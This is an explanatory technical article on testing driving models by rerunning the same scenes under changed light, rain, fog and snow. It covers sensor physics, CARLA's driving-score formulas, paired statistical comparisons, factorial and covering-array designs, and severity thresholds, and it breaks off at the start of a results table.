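# Testing self-driving models under changed light, weather and time of day in the same scene

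## What is held fixed, what is changed and what is measured

A driving model is learned software that turns sensor data into steering and speed, or into a planned path for a vehicle to follow. An end-to-end model does this with one network trained as a whole, while a modular system has separate perception, planning and control. Both depend on data from their cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and light and weather change that data even when the road and the traffic stay the same. In a matched comparison, the tester runs the same traffic situation twice, changes only the light or the weather between runs, and compares the results to measure how much the change affects the driving.

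For example, a tester might run the same left turn at a city junction at noon and again at night. The ego vehicle, which the model under test drives, turns across the oncoming lane into a side street while a pedestrian crosses that street. The pedestrian walks the same line at the same pace in both runs. The ego vehicle might stop at noon but hit the pedestrian at night.

The tests hold the scene fixed and change environmental factors. The scene consists of the road, the route, the objects beside it and the behaviour of the agents (other vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and animals). The environmental factors include the height of the sun, rain, fog and road wetness. Each factor has levels, such as noon and night for the height of the sun. Two runs of one scene form a matched pair if they are designed to differ only in environmental conditions. Repeated runs with identical settings can also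 end differently, and this run-to-run noise can be mistaken for an effect of the light.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, tested TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that takes camera images and lidar data, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, similar to the turn described above, the car turns through dense traffic with a pedestrian on the road during the turn or just after it. In a night run, the model did not react in time. The pedestrian was barely visible in the camera image until the headlights reached them, a couple of frames before the collision.

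Zimmerlin and colleagues point to the training data, as well as the darkness, as a possible cause of the failure. TransFuser++ learned by imitating a rule-based driver program that brakes before the pedestrian appears in the image. By the time the headlamps lit the pedestrian, the ego vehicle was in a situation absent from the training data, and the model had never learned to brake from there. Researchers call conditions that are absent from the training data, or rare in it, out-of-distribution. Zimmerlin and colleagues do not report a noon run of the same turn. Such a run would help to show whether the light made a difference, but not whether it did so by degrading the camera image or by leading the vehicle into a situation missing from the training data.

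### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the tester feeds recorded sensor data to the model and scores its outputs, for instance against the steering of the human who drove the route, but the outputs do not control the vehicle. In a closed-loop test they do, so each decision changes the next camera image. If the model starts to brake 0.3 seconds too late in a night scene, an open-loop test shows a few frames with the wrong speed. In a closed-loop test at 30 km/h, the vehicle travels 2.5 metres further before it begins to slow, which may be enough to cause a collision.

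In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) compared open-loop error with closed-loop driving on a real car. They altered camera images in dozens of ways, first on a recording and then live while a small end-to-end steering model drove a Volkswagen Passat along a public street at 20 km/h. Artificial raindrops gave a mean squared steering error of 0.80 on the recording, yet the car finished its route at the highest severity. A filter that keeps only fine image detail gave an error of 0.10, but at its highest severity the car collided after 96% of the route. The test covered only one street and one simple model, but it shows that a small open-loop difference between noon and night is not by itself evidence of safe driving at night.

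### Success, route completion and the driving score

The simplest closed-loop score is the success rate, the share of runs that succeed. It depends heavily on how success is defined. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, counted a run as successful if the vehicle reached its goal within a time limit. Collisions were logged but did not end the run, so a vehicle could hit a pedestrian and still succeed. Bench2Drive, a later set of 220 short CARLA routes, is far stricter and counts a route as a success only if it receives a perfect driving score.

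That driving score comes from CARLA's public leaderboard, to which research teams submit driving models. It has two ingredients. Route completion, R, is the percentage of the route distance that the vehicle covers. Infractions are collisions, red-light violations and similar events, and they enter through a factor P between 0 and 1:

driving score = R × P

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the factor at

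P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where n is the number of infractions of one type and c is the weight of that type. A collision with a pedestrian weighs 1.0, a collision with another vehicle 0.7 and a red-light violation 0.4.

Suppose the noon run covers the whole route without an infraction and scores 100. At night the vehicle hits the pedestrian, runs a red light and gets stuck after 80% of the route. P is then 1 / (1 + 1.0 + 0.4), or about 0.42, and the driving score is 80 × 0.42, or about 33, which is 67 points lower than at noon.

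The size of that loss depends partly on the formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the previous version, multiplies together a separate factor for each infraction, 0.50 for the pedestrian collision and 0.70 for the red light. P becomes 0.35, so the same night run scores 28. CARLA advises against comparing results across the two versions.

The reason for the change matters for weather tests. Under the old formula, every further infraction multiplies the whole score by a number below one, so a model can score higher on a long route by stopping early. Zimmerlin and colleagues demonstrated this on routes of roughly ten kilometres, where TransFuser++ scored 0.96 when it kept driving and 5.10 when they made it halt after about a tenth of the route. A model that stopped in fog could therefore outscore the same model driving on in clear air. The new formula removes this incentive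 because the score keeps rising with distance if infractions come at a steady rate.

Different failures can produce the same driving score. A vehicle that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 100 × 0.5 = 50, and so does one that drives faultlessly to the halfway point and stays there. Anyone comparing noon with night therefore needs route completion and the list of infractions as well as the driving score. Finer measures help when both runs succeed. Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded cross-track error (the sideways distance between the car and a reference path) and steering jitter (the average change from one steering command to the next). In some of their runs, the car reached the end of the route even though its steering was visibly unsteady.

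### What darkness and low sun do to the sensors

A camera is a passive sensor. Each pixel adds up the light that reaches it during the exposure, and distance has to be inferred. Lidar and radar emit their own energy. Lidar typically times the echo of a laser pulse to measure distance. Radar measures distance and speed from the echo of radio waves, but in much coarser detail. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026) trace each sensor's typical failures to these principles in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*.

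In darkness fewer photons reach each pixel, and their number varies randomly by about its square root. This variation is about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and 10% for one that collects 100, and it appears in the image as grain. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs the image because the vehicle moves farther during it. At 30 km/h a vehicle covers about 8 centimetres in 10 milliseconds and 25 centimetres in 30. Headlamps help only over a limited distance, since their light weakens as it spreads, and they point where the vehicle points. In the left turn the beam reaches the side street late, so the pedestrian is in the dark for most of the time when the vehicle could still brake comfortably.

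Lidar and radar need no daylight, but a driving model may make poor use of them. TransFuser++ receives lidar data and still hit the pedestrian at night. In another scenario that Zimmerlin and colleagues describe, the model moved into the oncoming lane to pass a construction site and failed to return once the traffic cones had left the camera image, although the lidar still registered the cones. Zimmerlin and colleagues suspect that the model relied too much on the camera.

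Low sun creates the opposite problem, too much light in one part of the image. Iqbal and colleagues say an automotive camera needs a dynamic range of about 120 decibels or more, a ratio of a million to one between the brightest and darkest detail, to capture bright sky and shaded road in one picture. A pixel that receives more light than the camera can handle saturates and records plain white, whatever is there. Stray light in the lens reduces contrast in the rest of the image, and long shadows create hard edges on the road where there is no object. Short exposures prevent saturation, but many LED traffic lights pulse faster than the eye can follow, and a short exposure can fall between pulses and show the signal as unlit. Bright daylight is therefore not a fault-free baseline. Sunlight also adds background noise and sometimes false points to lidar data, but has little effect on radar.

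### What rain does to the sensors and the road

Rain affects sensing in the air, on the sensor and on the road. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) observed fixed targets up to 250 metres away through two years of British weather, with radar, lidar and cameras side by side. In most conditions, rain affects radar less than lidar or cameras. But on one October day in 2022, when rain exceeded 100 millimetres an hour with some hail, the radar echo from a target at 175 metres dropped by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its strength, and almost vanished.

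In a second, much lighter spell of rain the same day, under 7 millimetres an hour, drops on the camera housing's window at times blurred the image more than the heavy rain had. The lidar return weakened in the downpour but showed no strong link to the rain rate in the lighter spell. All three sensors needed time to recover after heavy rain, probably because windows and targets were still wet. A simulated shower that only draws streaks in the air leaves out water on the sensor window, which may have the larger effect. The sensors were stationary, so the measurements do not include spray from other vehicles or drops that travel across a moving windscreen.

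A wet road also reflects headlamps and traffic lights, which puts bright shapes in the image where there are no lamps. It offers less grip too, so a model can do worse in rain even with perfect sensor data. Braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g the acceleration of gravity. If water lowers μ from 0.8 to 0.5, a vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop instead of 12, not counting any delay in recognising the pedestrian.

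### Fog, and a calculation

Fog consists of droplets a few thousandths to a few hundredths of a millimetre across, which scatter light out of its path. The Beer-Lambert law gives the share that gets through:

transmission = exp(−a d)

The fraction of light left after travelling d metres through fog is exp(−ad), where a is the extinction coefficient, which is larger in denser fog. Visibility, V, is by convention the distance at which 5% of the light is left, so exp(−aV) = 0.05 and V = ln(20)/a, or about 3/a.

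In fog, a camera's image of a pedestrian mixes a share t of the light from the pedestrian, where t is the transmission, with a share 1 − t of daylight scattered by the fog in between. The pedestrian's contrast against a foggy background is therefore proportional to t. With a visibility of 100 metres, the attenuation coefficient a is 0.03 per metre. At a distance of 50 metres, t is exp(−1.5), so about 22% of the contrast is left. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so its transmission is exp(−3) and about 5% of the signal is left.

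*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applies these laws in a simulated dataset that contains every scene in clear air and in three densities of fog. The last two columns below are calculated from its coefficients for an object at 50 metres.

| Fog | a (per metre) | Visibility | Camera contrast left | Lidar signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.018 | 165 m | 41% | 17% |
| Moderate | 0.030 | 100 m | 22% | 5% |
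| Dense | 0.060 | 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

Besides weakening the lidar signal, fog droplets scatter light straight back to the sensor. *FogDrive* and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) treat this backscatter in the same way. Where it is stronger than the weakened echo of the real object, the simulated lidar reports a phantom point closer to the vehicle instead of the object. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues against any fixed conversion from visibility to backscatter, because backscatter also depends on droplet size. Two fogs with a visibility of 100 metres can therefore look alike to a person but produce different lidar data.

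The camera figure also assumes daylight. At night the headlamps have to light the pedestrian through the fog, so the light crosses it twice, as the lidar pulse does. By the same law, the camera then receives about 5% of the light from a pedestrian at 50 metres instead of 22%, and the lit fog adds glare. Night and fog together can therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which statisticians call an interaction.

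Radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, far larger than a fog droplet, so Panwar and colleagues leave their radar data unchanged. But Smith and colleagues found that their radar echoes faded over several hours during a real fog, while the visibility stayed about the same. They attribute this to water that collected on the sensor and the targets, so fog may weaken radar by wetting these surfaces even if the droplets in the air do not.

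### Snow

Snowflakes are much larger than fog droplets. A camera records the near ones as pale blobs or streaks, and lidar registers some of them as objects in empty air. On the ground, snow hides lane markings and kerbs, brightens the whole image and usually reduces grip more than water does. It can also cake over a sensor. The general ranking in *ObsDriveBench* (2026) holds in falling snow, as it does in rain and fog. Camera images lose contrast and gain noise, lidar data becomes sparse and unstable, and radar is sturdier but gives only a coarse outline. Careful measurements are harder to find for snow than for rain. Smith and colleagues recorded very few instances of snow at their site in two years.

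### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate, which can include road types, speeds, times of day and limits on rain or visibility. Developers need to know where performance drops so that they can set the boundary of the domain before that point, with a margin for error. They also need to know which condition causes the drop, because the vehicle must detect that condition approaching in time to slow down, stop or hand over control.

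Such a boundary is difficult to write as a single number. The international standard ISO 34503 specifies that a rainfall rate should be given with the period and area it applies to, and it recommends visibility as a measure for fog. But Smith and colleagues found no one-to-one relation between these quantities and the state of the sensors. Even with five raindrop gauges on one field, their rainfall rate was uncertain by up to about 20 millimetres an hour in the heaviest rain. They conclude that a system relying only on weather measurements would need very cautious limits at first, and that it may be better for the vehicle to monitor how well its own sensors work.

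## The logic of a matched comparison

In a matched comparison, the size of the measured effect and how much of it could be chance depend on how the tester defines the effect of a condition and arranges the runs.

### The effect of a condition

Y(m, s, e, u) is the outcome of a single run, where m is the driving model, s is the scene, e is the environment (the complete set of light and weather settings) and u is the random draw. The draw covers whatever the tester leaves to chance, such as the grain in a simulated camera image or the moment when a car in the background changes lane. Y can be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a driving score, or the distance left between the bumper and a pedestrian.

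In the left turn described earlier, Y is 1 at noon and 0 at night, a difference of −1. Another junction might give a difference of 0. The effect of night on model m is the mean of these differences:

effect of night on m = mean over s and u of [Y(m, s, night, u) − Y(m, s, noon, u)]

The subtraction takes place within each scene, so the effect of a junction that is difficult at any hour lowers both scores and largely cancels out. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) likewise defines the effect of a policy as the difference between paired runs. One run in each pair simulates an economy with a basic income and the other simulates it without one. Both start from the same random seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random numbers.

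The mean depends on which scenes are tested. Night may not affect a model's driving on an empty motorway but make it much worse at junctions with pedestrians, so a test set made up mostly of motorways will show a small effect. The mean also depends on the baseline, which might be noon with hard shadows or an overcast afternoon. A mean of −0.10 could result from a model failing 10 scenes in 100 only at night and none only at noon, or 30 only at night and 20 only at noon.

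### Why pairing makes the estimate more precise

For n scenes, the variance of the estimated effect is

variance = (v₁ + v₀ − 2 cov) / n

v₁ is the variance of the outcomes at night, v₀ is the variance at noon, and cov is the covariance between the night and noon outcomes. The covariance is positive when scenes that go well at noon also tend to go well at night. If the tester drives one set of routes at noon and an unrelated set at night, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is larger. Miller (2024) derives the same formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for two language models that answer the same questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an unpaired calculation counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice.

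The covariance has two parts. One comes from the scenes, because a busy junction is harder than an empty road in any light. The other comes from the random draw within a scene. For example, a background car that cuts in early makes the route harder at both noon and night, provided it does so in both runs. Repeating the same routes with fresh random numbers keeps only the first part. Using the same seed in both runs, a technique called common random numbers, can add the second.

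When v₁ and v₀ are equal and the outcomes have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ. Pairing therefore gives the same precision as twice as many unpaired runs when the correlation is 0.5, and ten times as many when it is 0.9. Sharma found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 across 22 seeds. With 44 runs, one estimate of the fall in wealth inequality had a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.052 when calculated with pairing, but the interval included zero when the runs were treated as independent. Those seeds affected both the training of the simulated government's policy and the test, so the figures do not carry over to a driving model that has already finished training.

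Pairing can also make a comparison less precise. When a tester compares low morning sun with low evening sun, eastbound routes have glare in the morning and westbound routes have it in the evening. Routes with good outcomes in one condition then tend to have bad outcomes in the other, so the covariance is negative and the variance of the difference is larger than it would be for two unrelated sets of routes.

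Giving two runs the same random seed often removes less of the random difference between them than it should. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain why this happens in epidemic simulations, most of which take all their random numbers from a single sequence. Once one run uses a number that the other does not, every later number can be used for a different purpose. In a driving simulator with the same design, the ego vehicle might wait longer at a junction at night, so that one more car enters the scene and uses a random number. The remaining cars could then behave differently for reasons unrelated to the light.

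Their remedy is to give each type of decision its own sequence of random numbers, move every sequence to a known position at each time step, and give each agent a fixed place in it. A car that changes lane at the twentieth second then uses the same random number in both runs, even if another car has joined the traffic. For some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold. The cars can still behave differently when they react to the ego vehicle, but the changed light causes those differences, so they are part of its effect. Some simulators produce differences even with identical settings, and no arrangement of seeds removes them.

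*Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* repeats a textbook warning about simulations of factories and call centres.

According to this 2013 study, the only way to find out how much common random numbers helped is to run the simulation again without them. In a weather test, the tester can learn something about this without rerunning anything, by calculating v₁, v₀ and the covariance from the paired results. But this covariance combines the contributions of the scenes and the seeds, and only extra runs with fresh random numbers can separate them.

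### Repeats and related routes

Testers can also reduce the variance by repeating each pair with new random draws and averaging the results. If each of n scenes has K repeated pairs, the variance of the estimated effect is

variance = (variance between scenes + variance between repeats / K) / n

Repeats shrink only the second term. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows the effect of pairing and repeats on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems for language models. The smallest difference between two typical models that would count as significant was 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

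For a fixed number of runs, using new scenes is still better than repeating the same ones, because a larger n shrinks both terms. Repeats make sense when scenes are expensive to build, as on a test track, or when the tester wants to know about one particular junction.

The formula assumes that the scenes are independent. Two hundred routes through four simulated towns may share the same few junction layouts and street lamps, so they provide less information than 200 unrelated routes. Miller found the same problem in reading tests with many questions about one passage. Accounting for these groups made the standard error (the square root of the variance) up to three times as large.

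### A worked example with 200 routes

Suppose a model drives 200 routes by day and again at night. It passes 170 by day and 150 at night, so its success rate falls from 85% to 75%. The paired results look like this:

| | Pass at night | Fail at night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass by day | 145 | 25 | 170 |
| Fail by day | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 30 routes on which day and night disagree. If night made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of five or fewer heads in 30 tosses and doubles the sum to allow for a split in the other direction:

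p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,5)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0003

C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k routes from 30. An unpaired test of the same totals, 170 out of 200 against 150 out of 200, gives a p-value of about 0.01. Both results would usually count as significant, but chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 3,000 tests by the paired calculation and about once in 80 by the unpaired one.

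The tester needs a confidence interval to estimate the size of the effect, because the p-value does not measure it. The variances are 0.1275 by day and 0.1875 at night, and the covariance is 0.0875, so the standard error of the loss is 2.6 percentage points with pairing and 4.0 without. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15 points with pairing and from about 2 to 18 without. An unpaired test would need about 450 routes in each condition to match the precision of the paired test with 200.

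Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version because it is too cautious. Across 9,595 combinations of settings, its average false alarm rate was 2%, although the permitted rate was 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and never exceeded the 5% limit in their calculations. In the example, the mid-p value is 0.0002, and the choice of version makes no difference. With only eight disagreements, split seven to one, the exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p test 0.039. A test set with few disagreements provides little evidence, however many routes it contains. With five disagreements, all in the same direction, the exact p-value is still 0.0625.

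The five routes that the model passed only at night may be chance results, or darkness may have helped, perhaps by removing hard shadows. Repeated runs can distinguish these explanations. Running only the 170 daytime successes at night would save time but distort the comparison. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the model would fail a few of the same routes on a second attempt, even by day. This design would also leave out every route on which the model does better at night.

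Testing many conditions requires a further correction. If a tester compares 20 conditions that have no effect with noon at the 5% level, on average one will seem harmful or helpful. Holm's correction orders the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, apply it to paired tests between driving models on the same routes and seeds.

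### Comparing two models by their drops

A tester may want to know whether darkness affects model A more than model B. The comparison then uses four runs of each scene, one by day and one at night for each model:

difference of drops = [Y(A, day) − Y(A, night)] − [Y(B, day) − Y(B, night)]

The tester calculates this value for each scene and averages the results. The standard error comes from the spread of these values, so it accounts for the pairing. It is often larger than the standard error for a single drop, because each value combines four uncertain outcomes.

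Suppose model A's success rate falls from 95% by day to 80% at night, and model B's falls from 80% to 75%. A's drop of 15 points is 10 points larger than B's, but A is still 5 points better at night. Choosing B for its smaller drop would lead to more failures in both conditions.

Mallak and Maalouf trained two versions of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and tested them in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded drives. One version received single images and the other received the last 16. The single-image version succeeded in 100% of runs in its training conditions and in 63.3% when one factor changed. The 16-image version went from 61.0% to 60.5%. Mallak and Maalouf describe the models with several images as more resilient to the first change, but the 16-image version started from a much lower success rate and still did slightly worse than the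 single-image version after the change. They also report that the single-image version did better on average across all changed conditions.

The size of a drop also depends on the model's daytime success rate and the difficulty of the test. A model that succeeds in 5% of daytime runs cannot lose more than 5 percentage points at night. A test set can also be so easy that a model passes nearly every route in both conditions, even though darkness has removed most of its safety margin. Harder scenes or a finer measure can reveal the loss hidden by this ceiling effect.

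When success rates are near 100%, measuring the change in percentage points can rank two models differently from measuring it as a ratio of failure rates. If one model falls from 99% to 97% and another from 90% to 85%, the second loses more points. But the first model's failures have tripled, from 1% to 3%, while the second's have risen by half, from 10% to 15%. The difference in points is the number of additional failures to expect per hundred runs, and the ratio is how many times higher the failure rate is under the changed condition. Readers can calculate both if a report gives all four success rates. For choosing between two models for night driving, comparing their success rates at night matters most.

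### One factor at a time, or all combinations

So far only one condition has changed. The simplest way to study several is to start from a baseline and change one factor at a time. Suppose a model has these success rates:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 85% |
| Rain | 90% | 60% |

A tester who changes one factor at a time finds that night lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points and rain lowers it by 5. If these effects simply added up, the success rate on a rainy night would be 80%. The true rate is 60%, but the tester misses this because they never test night and rain together. The 20-point gap is the interaction, which also equals the difference between the effect of night in rain (30 points) and its effect on a dry road (10 points). Statistics textbooks often halve this figure, so published interactions can be compared directly only if they use the same definition.

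A factorial design runs every combination of the chosen levels, so testers can measure the interaction. It also uses runs efficiently because, as the textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* points out, every observation contributes to the estimate of every factor. With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the average effect of night is estimated from 200 night runs and 200 day runs, and the average effect of rain from 200 runs with rain and 200 without. For comparisons of the same size, a tester who changes one factor at a time needs 200 runs in each of three cells, or 600 runs instead of 400.

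Interactions are harder to measure than single effects. With 100 unrelated routes in each cell, the 20-point interaction would have a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval from 6 to 34, while the loss from night on a dry road would have a standard error of about 4 points. Running the same routes in all four cells usually reduces both standard errors.

Two conditions can also interact in their effect on success rates without reinforcing each other physically. Suppose a vehicle stops 10 metres short of a pedestrian on a dry day, and night and rain each take away 6 metres. With either one alone, the vehicle still stops 4 metres short. With both, it needs 2 metres more than it has and hits the pedestrian. The effects on stopping distance simply add, but only the combination causes a failure. Testers can check for this by recording the distance as well as the outcome. Joint effects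 can also be smaller than the sum of the separate ones, and Mallak and Maalouf measured cases of both kinds.

### Dividing a joint loss between the factors

On a rainy night the model loses 35 points compared with a dry day. Developers may want to know how much of this to assign to darkness and how much to rain, but the order of the changes affects the answer:

- If night comes first, it takes away 10 points (95 to 85), and rain then takes away 25 (85 to 60).
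- If rain comes first, it takes away 5 points (95 to 90), and night then takes away 30 (90 to 60).

The Shapley split averages each factor's effect over the possible orders of changing the factors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. Night's share is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and rain's is (25 + 5)/2 = 15, which add up to the 35. With two factors, each one's share is its separate effect plus half of the interaction. With four factors there are 24 orders, and the tester needs results for all 16 combinations of changed and unchanged factors.

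Under this rule, the shares always add up to the total loss, a factor that never changes the result gets a share of zero, and two factors with identical effects get equal shares. But dividing the interaction equally is a convention, and no measurement could show that 10 of the 20 points belong to rain.

The shares also do not predict how much a repair would help. If better headlamps made night as easy as day, the model would gain 30 points in rain and 10 on a dry road, not the 20 points attributed to night. The shares depend on the levels of rain and light the tester chose, so heavier rain or a brighter street would produce a different split. They are averages over many runs and cannot show how much each condition contributed to a single collision.

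With matched routes, researchers can ask a more concrete question: how many routes fail only when both conditions are present? Suppose the percentages come from 100 routes, and a route that fails in one condition also fails when the other is added. Of the 35 additional failures on a rainy night, 10 already occur on a dry night and 5 on a rainy day. If these are 15 different routes, 20 routes fail only when both conditions are present. If the 5 are among the 10, the number is 25. The success rates are the same in either case, so researchers need the results for each route to tell which is correct.

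### Covering every pair with fewer runs

The number of runs in a factorial design grows quickly with each added factor. Testing sun height, rain, fog and road wetness at five levels each, for example, gives 625 combinations, which means 125,000 runs for one model on 200 routes.

A covering array is a smaller set of combinations that includes every pair of levels at least once, or every triple if the tester wants more coverage. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that construct such arrays, including ACTS and PICT. Here 25 combinations are enough to cover every pair, and no smaller set could, because the levels of sun and rain alone form 25 pairs.

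The construction numbers the levels of each factor from 0 to 4 and takes all 25 combinations of sun level a and rain level b. The fog level is the remainder when a + b is divided by 5, and the wetness level is the remainder when a + 2b is divided by 5. For example, sun 3 and rain 4 give fog 2 and wetness 1. For any two of the four factors, each of the 25 possible pairs of levels then appears exactly once.

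Such a design is good at finding failures that depend on one or two factors, but it has several gaps:

- It leaves out most combinations of three levels. There are 500 of these and the 25 runs contain 100, so a failure that needs three particular levels has a one-in-five chance of being in the test at all. Covering every triple takes at least 125 runs.
- It contains each pair only once. If a model fails in 30% of runs with heavy rain and low sun, a single run misses the problem 70% of the time. Running the 25 combinations on all 200 routes helps with this and still takes only 5,000 runs.
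- It does not show which pair caused a failure, since every run contains six pairs.
- It may include impossible weather. With sun level 2 and rain level 4, the formula gives wetness 0, a dry road in the heaviest rain. The tester has to remove such runs and cover their remaining pairs elsewhere.

The array is also poorly suited to measuring effects. Because the sun and rain levels determine the fog level, an apparent effect of fog could be an interaction between sun and rain, a problem called aliasing. Running a larger fraction of the full design can make aliasing less harmful. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment* tested six changes to an audit report in 32 of the 64 possible combinations, and each single effect was aliased only with a five-factor interaction. The researchers assumed that interactions of four or more factors were negligible. With the 25-run array, the tester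 would have to assume that two-factor interactions are negligible, which is hard to defend because night and fog interact through the physics of light.

Coverage of all pairs of weather levels also does not measure how much the traffic varies. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is broad enough, counts pairs that involve the behaviour of road users as well, on the grounds that driving failures often arise from interactions between context and behaviour. Even then, a high coverage percentage may be misleading, because it depends on how the tester chose the factors and divided them into levels. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful.

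One response is to treat each level as a range and draw values from it. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a procedure that first covers the combinations of ranges and then samples values within them, often according to how common those values are on real roads. This can test conditions between the fixed levels, but sampling by frequency will seldom select rare extremes.

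### Severity curves and failure thresholds

Two levels of fog show that fog matters, but not where the trouble starts. For that the tester runs the same scenes at several levels of severity and plots the success rate against them. Suppose the results are as follows, with the extinction coefficient a calculated as 3 divided by the visibility:

| Visibility | a (per metre) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
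| Clear air | about 0 | 95% |
| 400 m | 0.0075 | 94% |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 92% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 80% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 45% |

If the developers require a success rate of 90%, the failure threshold lies between 200 and 100 metres. Linear interpolation in a between the two points puts it at about 170 metres. With 200 routes, the standard error of the 92% figure is about 2 points. A true rate of 90% would move the threshold to 200 metres, and a true rate of 94% would move it to about 155. The boundary of the operational design domain therefore needs a margin for this statistical error, in addition to any other margins.

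The average over the five levels is 81%. A second model that succeeded in 81% of runs at every level would have the same average but would not meet the 90% requirement even in clear air. Averages over severity levels also depend on the spacing of the levels, which is often arbitrary. When visibility falls from 400 to 200 metres, a rises by 0.0075 per metre, but when it falls from 100 to 50 metres, a rises by four times as much.

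Each scene can also have its own threshold, the lightest fog in which the model fails. The tester can find it by repeatedly halving the range of fog densities, and seven runs narrow that range to less than one hundredth of its original width. This works only if the model keeps failing in fog thicker than the threshold and chance does not decide individual runs, and neither is guaranteed. A vehicle might hit a pedestrian in moderate fog but stay still in dense fog, so that collisions become rarer while route completion falls. Difficulty does not rise or fall steadily with sun height either, because a sun just above the horizon can be worse for a camera than noon or dusk.

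Thresholds also shift when a second factor changes. A model that meets the 90% requirement down to a visibility of 170 metres by day might need 300 metres at night. A tester who measures the fog curve only by day would then set the minimum visibility for night driving far too low.

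## Experiments in driving simulators

A graphics simulator computes each camera image from a three-dimensional model of the road, the objects and the light, so a tester can darken the sky and leave everything else where it was. This is impossible on a real street.

### Setting the weather in CARLA

The first version of CARLA offered weather presets, and *CARLA* names 14 of them, such as "Clear Midday" and "Soft Rain Sunset". A preset could change the sun's position and colour, the sky's brightness, fog, cloud, rain and puddles all at once. Later versions have a separate number for each. Cloudiness, rain, puddles, wetness and fog density run from 0 to 100, the sun's height from −90 to 90 degrees and its compass direction from 0 to 360 degrees. The settings are independent of the route and of each other, so a tester can put puddles under a clear sky to study reflections alone, but can also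 choose weather that never occurs.

Panwar and colleagues simulated night by changing only the sun's angle, which they set to −90 degrees, directly below the ground. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a study of how to turn clear images into bad-weather ones, changes more settings and draws each at random from a range that depends on the condition. Fog density, for example, is between 0 and 0.1 for clear images and between 5 and 15 for night images. A driving test with these ranges would measure the combined effect of darkness and thin fog, even though it would be labelled "night".

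The settings are also not physical measurements. At a fog density of 40, for example, visibility in metres also depends on how far from the camera the fog starts and how quickly it thins with height. Two studies that report the same fog density may therefore have tested models at different visibilities.

Tyre grip has to be set separately, because the rain and puddle settings change the camera image but not the friction. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which uses a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) to adjust a vehicle's safety margins, gives dry roads a friction coefficient of 0.8, wet roads 0.4 and snow 0.2. CARLA has no snow surface, so the researchers laid a texture of snow and slush over the road. By the braking formula given earlier, a vehicle at 60 km/h needs 18 metres to stop on the dry surface, 35 on the wet one and 71 on snow.

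### Keeping the traffic the same

CARLA places vehicles and pedestrians at random and gives them random clothes and paint. A seed controls the placement, and according to the *CARLA* paper, the same seed gives the same behaviour. Other sources of variation need their own controls. Panwar and colleagues, for example, advance the simulation in fixed steps of 0.05 seconds and override the traffic-light cycle. Even so, CARLA can produce different runs from identical settings. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) therefore averages three runs.

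Scripts give tighter control over the encounter being tested. If a pedestrian starts to cross at a fixed time, a vehicle that drives more slowly at night arrives after the pedestrian has gone, which makes the night run easier. A script can avoid this by starting the pedestrian when the ego vehicle reaches a set point. The crossing then begins with the vehicle at the same distance in both runs, though the time and the vehicle's speed still differ.

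### New weather and new towns in 2017

The first CARLA experiments compared a modular system with two end-to-end networks, one that learned by imitating human drivers and one that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). All three trained in one town under four weather conditions: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime after rain. The test conditions were a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. The percentages below are success rates on the hardest task, navigation among cars and pedestrians.

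| | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
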